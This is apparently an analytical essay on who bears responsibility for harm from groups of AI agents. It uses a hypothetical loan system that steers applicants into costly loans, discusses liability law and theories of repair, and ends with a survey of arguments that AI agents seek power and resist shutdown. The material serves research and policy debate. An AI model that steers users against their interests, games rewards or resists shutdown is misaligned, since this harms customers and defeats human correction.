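In a Canadian small-claims case, Air Canada tried an excuse similar to the one critics fear. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

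In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and said that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

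The case's famous claim, that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity, is the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument rather than the airline's own words. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That argument would have covered its human employees too. In law, calling someone an agent usually makes it easier to hold the principal liable, because a principal is generally responsible for what an agent does on its behalf. So the airline would have gained nothing by showing that its chatbot was an agent in this sense.

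The decision supports the view that companies should answer for their software, but the case wasn't a hard test of that view. It involved one chatbot on one company's website, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal did not have to decide what happens when four suppliers' products cause harm together and each supplier says it took reasonable care.

### What California forbids defendants to argue

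California has turned the tribunal's conclusion into a general rule with a law known as AB 316. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) lists the final votes as 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

Under the rule, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants keep their other defences and may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether another person or entity was at fault.

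In *Request for Signature* (2025), the Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor of the bill, compared the forbidden defence to a negligent owner blaming a dangerous dog for biting someone. It pointed out that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who could sue only the AI would get nothing.

The law may have changed little in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. It also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system. The final text addresses this by listing what defendants may still present.

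An applicant suing under this law would probably face most of the arguments that make the loan system a difficult case. Company D could not claim that its negotiator had acted on its own, but it could claim that it could not have foreseen how the orchestrator would use the negotiator's record, and that the bank was at fault for combining the two. Both of these claims could be true, and neither depends on calling anything an agent.

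The text may also leave a gap for groups. It stops defendants from blaming the AI that they developed, modified or used. Company D developed the negotiator but not the orchestrator, so it might be able to blame the orchestrator's autonomy unless the court regarded the four agents as a single AI system. Counting the group as one would then make it harder for company D to avoid responsibility, which is the opposite of what opponents of the label fear.

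### Blaming the group and the people together

Defenders of the label reply that saying a group acted doesn't excuse anyone. If a delivery driver injures a pedestrian while speeding to meet an impossible schedule, the driver and the employer can both be responsible. List, who thinks some companies are responsible in their own right, can blame a company without clearing its directors. Rubel and colleagues also find it plausible that groups can be responsible. They add that if a group's responsibility is just the responsibility of its members, those members are the ones who launder their agency.

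Calling the loan system an agent need not hide the people responsible, because a group can act without being fit to bear responsibility. An honest report could include the fact that the system steered applicants towards expensive loans, as an explanation of what happened, but it would be incomplete if it left out that the bank's managers were at fault for launching the system without a joint test.

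Refusing to talk about the group can also hide the people responsible. If investigators examined each agent separately, they might find that the checker had checked documents, the scorer had scored applicants, the negotiator had recorded which offers people accepted and the orchestrator had completed applications. Each agent would appear to have done its job, and the investigators would have no account of the steering. Opponents of the label can answer that investigators need only say that the bank combined four products and that the combination caused harm, which is often enough.

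It may not be enough when the bank's fault lies in ignoring what the system was aiming at. Suppose that three times the bank had capped the fee on one product and then seen the system move applicants to another expensive one. If the bank relied on a fourth cap, a court could find it careless because the pattern made the result predictable. The simplest way to state the pattern is that the system kept finding new ways to sell expensive loans. Here, treating the group as an agent would help establish what the bank should have known.

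A company can also defend itself by saying that its software did not make the decision. Killoran and Park discuss a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families allege that an algorithm wrongly denied care that doctors had approved, and that the insurer knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still in progress when Killoran and Park wrote. A rule against calling software an agent would not prevent this defence, and if the defence succeeded, the individual reviewers could end up in the moral crumple zone.

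Killoran and Park themselves insist that AI can't be responsible, but they don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame it. They treat such blame as a clue to what went wrong, and distinguish three kinds:

- People who say that they don't know how the system works point to a lack of transparency.
- People who say that they couldn't change its decision point to a loss of human control.
- People who say that it should never have been allowed to do something point to a breach of shared standards.

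If many applicants complain that "the system wouldn't show me any other loan", the bank should find out who removed the other options from the screen. Telling them that software can't be blamed would waste the information in their complaints. The three categories still need to be tested as a way of finding faults, since people may complain about whatever they happen to see.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn while in use can create a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what they do to be responsible for it. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but warn that claiming one can be a form of laundering. They imagine a toy robot that knocks over a child. If the manufacturer says that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, the company draws attention away from its decision to sell the toy without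 fully testing it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), called AI systems tools and said that they "are not responsible actors". But it also expected that they would eventually do some things that their owners didn't want and that couldn't be traced to a human design choice. The loan system could do this even if the bank had tested the four agents together, reviewed the logs every week and stopped the system at the first sign of steering. Applicants who had signed before the bank stopped it would still have ruinous loans, and we would find no person who had done something wrong, whether or not we called the group an agent.

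## The view that duties to repair harm do not need an agent

A borrower with a ruinous loan needs someone to cancel or correct it, even if nobody did anything wrong. People who hold this view start from that need and ask who should put things right. They think the bank can answer that question without first deciding whether its four AI agents count as one agent. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, likewise argues that philosophers of collective responsibility should stop concentrating on whether groups can intend and act.

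### Miller's grounds for a duty to repair

The political philosopher David Miller calls a duty of this kind remedial responsibility. Whoever bears it has a special obligation to put a bad situation right, beyond what everyone owes the person who suffers. Miller's main concern is deprivation in other countries, where many states could help and each can wait for the others to act. In a passage that Thom Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it, and concludes that we must hold some person or collective agent responsible for relieving it.

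To find out who that is, Miller looks for connections between the sufferer and those who might help. He lists six.

| Connection | What it means | Who has it in the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the situation | The bank, and companies A and D, whose agents reinforced the pattern |
| Moral responsibility | Being to blame for it | The bank, if it skipped a joint test; perhaps nobody, if it was careful |
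| Outcome responsibility | Having made choices whose results are fairly one's own, even without fault | The bank, which chose to combine the agents |
| Benefit | Having gained from it | The bank, through interest, and any supplier paid per completed loan |
| Capacity | Being able to put it right | The bank, which can cancel a loan |
| Community | Having a tie to the sufferer, such as a shared nationality | Possibly the bank, if its customers own it |

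Only moral responsibility requires fault, so the bank could owe the applicants a remedy even if it had done everything properly. Adams (2014) gives a reason why this isn't unfair. A duty to make up for something that wasn't one's fault usually extends an earlier responsibility for how things would turn out, and it binds because people count on one another for outcomes. An applicant counts on her bank for a suitable loan, but not on company D, which she has probably never heard of.

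Miller doesn't rank the six connections. That isn't a problem while they all apply to the bank, but it becomes one if the bank goes bankrupt. Company D's negotiator did the most to cause the steering, company B earned the most from it, and company A has the most money. Someone who cares most about causes will want D to pay, and someone who wants the applicants to get their money soon will want A to pay.

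Capacity can also be ambiguous. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, gives the example of the strongest swimmer on a beach, who seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. Miller objects that "capacity" covers both how effective someone's help would be and how heavy a burden helping would be for them. Company C might be the only firm able to reassess every affected applicant's credit, but so small that the work would ruin it. A sensible arrangement would have C do the work and the bank pay for it.

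Brooks raises a more serious problem in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*. On Miller's theory, a state could cause deprivation, be morally responsible for it, and still owe no remedy because another state has stronger connections of other kinds. Similarly, company D could leave a rich bank to pay for a fault in D's own product. The bank could avoid this by refunding the applicants now and recovering the money from D later, as insurers often do. But somebody then has to work out what D did wrong, so this only postpones the argument about fault.

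### Young's social connection model

Some harms arise because many people follow accepted rules. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses clothing factories as its main example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, the contractor used many smaller factories, and those factories sent some of the work out to people's homes. Factory owners who paid their workers badly could say, often truthfully, that they would lose the order to a rival if they paid more.

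Young contrasts two models of responsibility in such a chain. On the liability model, we look for the party whose voluntary and informed action caused the harm, and finding that party tends to clear everyone else. On the social connection model, everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. The aim is to stop the harm from continuing, which people can do only by acting together. They may also have to question practices that everyone considers normal, such as spending more on advertising than on the people who make the clothes. Those with more power over the process have more responsibility. The workers have some too, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the factories best.

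*Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* recommends the model for outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms, where firms are entangled without being one firm. The loan system looks like such a case, but the model suits it only partly. Young was thinking of thousands or millions of people whose separate contributions nobody can trace, whereas the loan system has five organisations bound by contracts. Young also postponed the question of how to divide the responsibility to later work, so the model can't be used to determine who owes a particular applicant a refund.

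Young's model is more useful for a whole industry. Suppose every lender uses agents that learn from what customers accept. A bank that stops steering will then lose profit to its rivals. On Young's model, banks, suppliers and regulators should work together to change the practice, perhaps by agreeing that anyone who qualifies for a cheaper loan must see it first. It would be harsh to tell a ruined borrower that she shares this responsibility, but borrowers could reasonably expect a part in designing the rule.

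### Whether strangers can owe something together

A duty that several parties share may belong to the group or only to its members. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor and strangles them while the other five watch, and after five minutes the victim is dead. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more could very probably have done it without serious injury.

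Held argues that we would blame the five for failing to act as a group, because any reasonable person could see what they needed to do. She adds that in some cases we can blame people only for failing to organise themselves, not for failing to do what an organised group would have done.

*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) changes the story to test Held's claim that every member is to blame. One passenger calls the police and begs the others to help, but none of them will. The five have still failed to act together, but this passenger has done everything anyone could ask. Schmid concludes that the group can be to blame when a particular member isn't, and bases the group's responsibility on the strangers' shared awareness of the failure as their own.

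Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, thinks it is a mistake to say that the group has an obligation. Suppose a hundred people drop litter into a small lake on a hundred consecutive days, each with good reason to think that nobody else is doing it, and the fish die. Each person had a duty not to litter. But nothing could have had a duty not to kill the fish, because the hundred people could not find out about one another, let alone coordinate. Each of the subway passengers should watch what the others are doing and signal a willingness to join in, which may take only a nod.

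Lawford-Smith admits that this has an unwelcome consequence. If each passenger merely failed to signal, we can regret the victim's death but can't call it avoidable, because no agent had control over it. This seems too strong, since any two passengers could have prevented the death by acting together, and saying so doesn't require a third agent.

Stephanie Collins reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Precis of Group Duties*, which divides groups into three types. A collective, such as a university, has a way of making decisions that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition, such as liberals, has only a goal that its members know they share and are disposed to pursue together. Any other set of agents, such as humankind, is a combination. Collins argues that, of these, only collectives can have duties, because whoever has a duty must be able to fulfil it for the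 right reasons, and doing so requires making a decision.

Collins (2022), in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that groups such as "carbon emitters" have abilities, but argues that an obligation must be able to guide action. When people say that such a group ought to do something, Collins takes this to imply that its members should coordinate. They can sometimes do this by responding to one another. In other cases, *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (Collins 2013) argues that they should take steps to form a collective, which can then take on the duty itself.

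The bank and companies A to D are each collectives in this sense, since each has managers who can decide to pay for a mistake or correct it, but the five together probably aren't a collective. If a regulator announced that "the companies involved must put this right", each could wait for the others, and none would have been told specifically what to do. On Collins's view, each company should instead take a step towards joint action, such as sending its logs to the bank or calling a meeting. They could also set up a joint incident committee before launch. Collins allows that a group can be a collective even if it lasts only a few minutes, so even a short-lived committee with the power to decide could have a duty to repair.

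Before anyone discovers the steering, the five companies are like the people at the lake, because each sees only its own small part. Once the bank has sent them all a report on the steering, they are more like the passengers in the subway car. A company that then does nothing because the others are doing nothing is to blame at least for its own inaction.

If Collins and Lawford-Smith are right, a duty to repair does need an agent to carry it out. But that agent can be a bank that did nothing wrong, and nobody has to settle whether the bank's software is an agent too.

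### Giving repair work to the AI agents

The loan system could do much of the repair. It could search its records for applicants who qualified for a cheaper loan, calculate what each had overpaid and draft new contracts. With limited permission from the bank, it could also pay small refunds. None of this would require blaming the system. A sprinkler puts out fires without having a duty to do so, and the building's owner is at fault if it fails for lack of maintenance. Similarly, the bank would still have the duty to repair the harm after assigning the task to the system.

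Whether an AI group could ever have the duty itself depends on whether it can decide in Collins's sense, which is again a question about agency. The bank doesn't need to answer that question as long as a named manager has to finish the job if the software doesn't.

The group learned to steer by recording which offers people accepted, and it could learn to settle claims cheaply in the same way. Applicants who most need money might accept a refund of half what the bank owes them, and the negotiator might then offer half to everyone like them. The bank should therefore set the refund formula in advance and have someone outside the system check a sample of payments.

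### When agents choose one another

The law can already make people pay for harm regardless of who was most to blame, but its rules depend on somebody knowing who was working with whom. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, argues that three American doctrines become harder to apply when one AI agent picks others at run time.

The component-parts doctrine distinguishes the maker of a part from the firm that assembles the product. It assumes that the parts are fixed in advance. Suppose company A's orchestrator picks a different credit scorer from an open marketplace for each application. A court would have to decide whether A had assembled a product containing a scorer that nobody at A had heard of.

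Employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. To extend this rule to AI agents, a court must identify a principal who authorised what the agent did. If company A's orchestrator calls a scorer, which then calls a third company's fraud detector, it is unclear who authorised what the fraud detector did. Srinivasan adds that California's ban on using an AI system's autonomy as a defence doesn't settle which of several companies should pay.

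When several wrongdoers cause one harm, a court may hold them jointly liable. But the applicant must still connect each company to her loan, and she may have no evidence of that connection without a record of what the agents passed to one another.

The problem is real, but it can be overstated. Perhaps no human chose the particular scorer, but somebody at the bank or at A decided to let the orchestrator choose one. A builder who lets a foreman hire subcontractors can't disclaim responsibility for all of them just because the foreman picked them. The loan system as first described is an easier case, because the bank bought all four agents.

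Srinivasan proposes three reforms. At every hand-off between agents, a log should record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A common identity standard should make it possible to verify the developer. Legislators should decide how developers share liability when their agents combine without a human's direct approval. Some of the technology exists, such as the OpenTelemetry project's published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but no law requires companies to use it.

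Srinivasan offers three options for liability without choosing between them. Suppose an applicant has lost $10,000, a court attributes 40% of the fault to A, 40% to D and 20% to the bank, and D is insolvent.

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault | The applicant gets 6,000 dollars, because nobody pays D's share |
| Joint and several liability | The applicant can collect all 10,000 from A or the bank, which then has little chance of recovering D's share |
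| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | A bears the main responsibility unless it can show that it should not |

The presumption would help applicants most where the logs are poor, because A would have to explain what happened. It would also give A a reason to let its orchestrator work only with suppliers that A has checked. But it could be unfair to A here, because the bank told the orchestrator to complete applications, and A would have to prove that this instruction mattered more than A's own design.

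Tracing a failure to one agent is difficult even with full logs. Each hand-off in the loan system might look harmless, and the steering might be visible only across thousands of them. Repairing the harm requires less evidence, because the bank only needs to find the customers who overpaid, and it can do that from its own accounts.

### Makers of components in the EU's product liability directive

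The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes close to imposing a duty to repair harm without blame. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and a product's components can include software and connected digital services.

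If a product is defective, its manufacturer is liable. The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective, made the whole product defective, and became part of it under the main manufacturer's control. But the component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the main manufacturer's instructions. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

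This last rule would help company D. Its negotiator may have worked well at every other bank, and the fault may lie in how this bank combined it with a shared memory and an orchestrator. Liability would then fall mainly on whoever counts as the manufacturer of the whole system, which could be the bank if it assembled the system for its own use. But courts must also consider how a product may be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, so D would still have to take into account the products likely to be used with its negotiator.

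Liability is harder to settle when agents are combined at run time. A component is under the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates it, or authorises or consents to someone else integrating it. If A builds an orchestrator that selects other agents itself, a court would have to decide whether A consented to all of them in advance. If A did not, the maker of the scorer that the orchestrator selected may not be liable as the maker of a component, though it could still be liable for its own defective product.

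The directive would not help the applicant with a ruinous loan, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If the same four agents had managed her heating and burned down her house, she could claim under it. For the loan, she would have to rely on other law, such as consumer credit rules.

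### A limit on dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of humans and AI agents nobody can divide responsibility properly. They set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing the responsibility for an outcome among individual agents:

- Attributability: an agent bears responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome given what the agent knew and did.
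- Non-vacuity: at least one agent has a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: all the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. The autonomy of each AI agent in such a loop is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how far the agent acts on its own policy instead of its supervisor's, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in these loops, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop.

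Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that no member can foresee the loop's result with a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability axiom then limits each member's share to at most 1 − Λ. Attributability excludes everyone outside the loop, so the shares total at most *n*(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold they call the Accountability Horizon, the total is below 1 and completeness fails. The conflict involves only attributability, foreseeability and completeness.

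Suppose the bank employs someone to approve expensive loans, and the orchestrator and negotiator adapt to what she approves. These three form a loop, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If both AI agents act on their own policies 90% of the time and their beliefs are 80% independent, their autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each share of the responsibility is then at most 0.28, and the three shares add up to at most 0.84, so at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to no one. Better audits can't fix this unless they also make the agents less independent. If the agents didn't adapt to the employee's decisions, there would be no such loop and the theorem would not apply.

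The arithmetic is sound, but two of the steps before it are doubtful. Independence isn't the same as unpredictability. Few people can guess a strong chess program's next move, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner. Likewise, the bank might foresee that the system will steer weak applicants towards expensive loans, even if it can't predict any individual offer. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a related limit from a formula that includes the outcome's overall probability, but their final limit omits this term.

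They also infer that outsiders can't affect the loop's result, because an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the members respond to one another. But an outsider can change what the members respond to. A manager outside the loop who tells the orchestrator to complete more applications plainly affects the loans. If the manager can bear the missing 16%, the contradiction disappears. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran tests on 3,000 artificial groups, but they calculated the shortfall from the theorem's own formula, so the tests don't address either problem. They acknowledge that the tests show only that the model is internally consistent.

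Even if the theorem holds for every real system, it need not limit duties to repair harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga's framework has a separate function for remedies, and none of the four axioms restricts it. If an applicant has lost 10,000 dollars and each party pays only for its share of the blame, 1,600 dollars remain unpaid. But a duty based on capacity or benefit need not be limited to what the bank could foresee, so the bank can owe the whole amount. The shortfall would remain only if the law limited refunds in the same way as blame.

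Tibebu and Shemtaga note that courts can hold several defendants liable together for a harm that can't be divided. They plan to develop a method that assigns responsibility to sets of agents instead of individuals. Collins would object that a set of agents can't have a duty unless it can make decisions. An applicant would object too, because she can't collect money from a set that has no bank account.

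### Whether repair without blame is too lenient

A duty to pay can deter carelessness by itself, though critics of this view worry that companies will take less care if nobody blames them. Suppose steering costs applicants 600,000 dollars a year and a joint test costing 50,000 dollars would prevent half of that loss. A bank that has to refund every loss would avoid 300,000 dollars in refunds by running the test, whether or not anyone blames it.

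This works only if the party that could have prevented the harm pays the refunds. If the bank always pays because it is rich, company D has no reason to spend even 5,000 dollars on a better negotiator. It also depends on enough victims claiming refunds. If only one applicant in ten noticed the problem and asked for a refund, the bank would pay out 60,000 dollars a year and the test would save it 30,000, less than the test costs. Where victims can't easily see that someone has wronged them, which is likely with steering, a duty to refund those who complain is too weak. The bank would also have to either search for everyone affected or pay a penalty on top of the refunds.

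Condemning people for a harm is separate from repairing it. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* praises Young's model for directing Americans towards dismantling the institutions that make unjust wars more likely, but objects that it plays down their guilt as a people for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq. A bank could benefit from the same leniency. If its managers learned of the steering in April, let it run until the end of June to meet a sales target and then refunded everyone, the applicants would have their money back, but the managers would still deserve condemnation for knowingly letting people sign ruinous loans.

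Young would not excuse those at fault, since she calls blame indispensable to law and proposes her model as an addition to it. She argues for restraint in blaming because people who feel accused tend to look for someone else to accuse, which is easy when others did contribute. She supports this with political experience rather than experiments, but it is plausible for five companies that each hold part of the evidence. Company D might hand over its logs quickly if the only question were which customers to repay, but consult its lawyers first if the logs could prove it negligent.

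The bank could therefore refund applicants at once, without admitting fault, and leave blame to a later inquiry. That would be fair to the applicants only if the companies had to keep their logs and people who accepted a refund could still sue.

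## Whether a group without a shared goal can still seek power

The harm the loan system has done so far can mostly be repaired with money. A group of AI agents would be far more dangerous if it gathered money, computing power and freedom from interference until nobody could correct it. The usual argument for expecting this starts from a single agent with a goal. If the argument works only for single agents, a bank that mistakes a group agent for four separate programs will overlook the danger. But if a group without a shared goal can gain the same power, the bank has to watch for that whether or not it treats the group as one agent.

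### From a goal to the pursuit of power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to keep their goals unchanged, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known form of the argument. Bostrom holds that almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, could be combined with almost any level of intelligence. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. For example, a system that only wants to count the grains of sand on an island can count more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it places no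 value on its own survival.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates several steps needed to get from there to a loss of human control. Only some of these steps require a single, stable set of preferences.

| Premise | Does it need a single, stable set of preferences? |
|---|---|
| 1. The system has a final goal that extends into the future | Yes |
| 2. Power, resources and survival would help it reach almost any such goal | No, because this can be true of each member's own goal |
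| 3. The system will pursue these means | Only in part: it must keep preferring more power to less, but need not settle what the power is for |
| 4. It will pursue them so far that people permanently lose control | Usually, because it must go on accepting the costs, unless something else keeps up the pressure |

The drive to protect one's goals depends most directly on the first premise, since a group without a goal has none to protect. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that even a single agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

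Thorstad mainly objects that the leading defences of the argument don't establish the fourth premise. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders reply that an AI system may lack such scruples, since developers often reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such examples often involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons, though a reply in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do with money and tools.

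Even if every member of a group has real scruples, those scruples might not restrain the group. In the loan system, each agent took steps that made sense given its instructions, and no agent had to consider whether to ruin anyone.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Some AI researchers suspect that people who worry about power-seeking are projecting human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses this suspicion mathematically, using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy earns the most reward over time, where a reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its full value and γ is between 0 and 1.

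They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

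A simplified example shows why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent could stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will choose shutdown when shutdown has the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 cases, and will avoid it in the other 18.

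Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least half of the ways of reshuffling any reward function favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in their own small example. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

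The theorems assume the agent has one reward function and follows an optimal policy for it in a finite world whose state it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. "Most" in the theorems also counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

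The first assumption is the one that matters for groups. The bank's four agents each have their own instructions, so the theorems apply to the loan system only if one reward function describes what the four do together. Jørgensen and colleagues use roughly this condition to test for a collective agent.

Thorstad raises a problem that affects single agents too. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most reward functions would favour going there, and designers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that all those states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to how it will respond to shutdown.

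### Useful to have but not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the step from the second premise to the third. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI system that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

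Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer any option to another as the reverse. But three biases appear in more complicated choices:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
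- Sia is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later.

The third bias can be calculated in a simple case. Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and can take the day's prize or wait, but taking one ends the game. Sia will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all four others. If its desires are random, the chance of this is one in five, so there is an 80% chance that Sia waits on the first day.

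Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival or power, although this looks like Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology. Getting rid of humans might even reduce Sia's choices, since other agents tend to force it to make more decisions.

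Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of an argument that assumes nothing about an agent's goals, but real agents don't get their goals at random. A developer who tells an agent to maximise profit gives it a reason to seek money, whatever agents with random desires would do on average. Gallow accordingly calls for research into which desires AI systems are likely to have. Sia is also a single agent with one set of desires, so the bank can't use these results to predict how several agents that want different things will behave.

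### Three sub-agents and one budget

Suppose a bank gives three sub-agents a shared budget of $100,000. They can spend it on advertising (A), faster document checks (B) or a better credit model (C), and they decide by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Sub-agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Sub-agent 3 | C | A | B |

Sub-agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. As in the discursive dilemma, each member's preferences are consistent but the majority's are not. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to represent their goals as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. No such function could describe this majority's preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. If the group's goal is whatever the majority wants, the group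 has no consistent final goal and the first premise fails.

Turner and colleagues give a related warning about their result, which they describe as a vote among reward functions. In their example, shutdown has less power than a second state under most reward functions, and that second state has less power than a third under most reward functions. The two majorities may not be made up of the same reward functions, so there may be no majority for the whole ranking.

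A group that votes in a circle can waste a lot of money. If its current plan is C, a majority would pay $1,000 to switch to B, then another $1,000 to switch to A, and a third $1,000 to return to C. An orchestrator could prevent this by fixing the order of the votes:

- If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C.
- If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.
- If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B.

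The orchestrator can therefore get any result it likes, and an observer might mistake the orchestrator's preference for the group's.

All three sub-agents can still want a larger budget. Suppose an extra $100,000 is worth 3 points to a sub-agent if the group spends it on that sub-agent's first choice, 2 points if on its second, and 1 point if on its third. If each use is equally likely, every sub-agent expects to gain 2 points, so all three vote for more money. The group could seek money for years without agreeing how to spend it, which would satisfy the third premise but not the first.

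The sub-agents will vote against a larger budget if they could lose enough from how the group spends it. Suppose each sub-agent's third choice would pay for software that replaces that sub-agent, a loss of 8 points. Each sub-agent then expects (3 + 2 − 8)/3 = −1 point from a larger budget, so all three vote against it. But this depends on their not knowing how the group will spend the money. If they all know that the group will choose C, sub-agents 2 and 3 expect to gain 2 and 3 points, so they outvote sub-agent 1 and the group seeks the money.

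Members may also refuse if they would have to give up too much to get the money, or if each hopes the others will do the work. Even identical goals don't guarantee trust. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that AI systems will copy themselves to protect against damage, but that each copy will also want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

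Similar reasoning applies to switching the group off. If the bank can only stop all three sub-agents at once, they share an interest in preventing it. If it can also stop them one at a time, two of them may have no reason to protect the third, and may even gain its share of the budget. A bank that wants a single switch for emergencies could therefore install separate switches as well.

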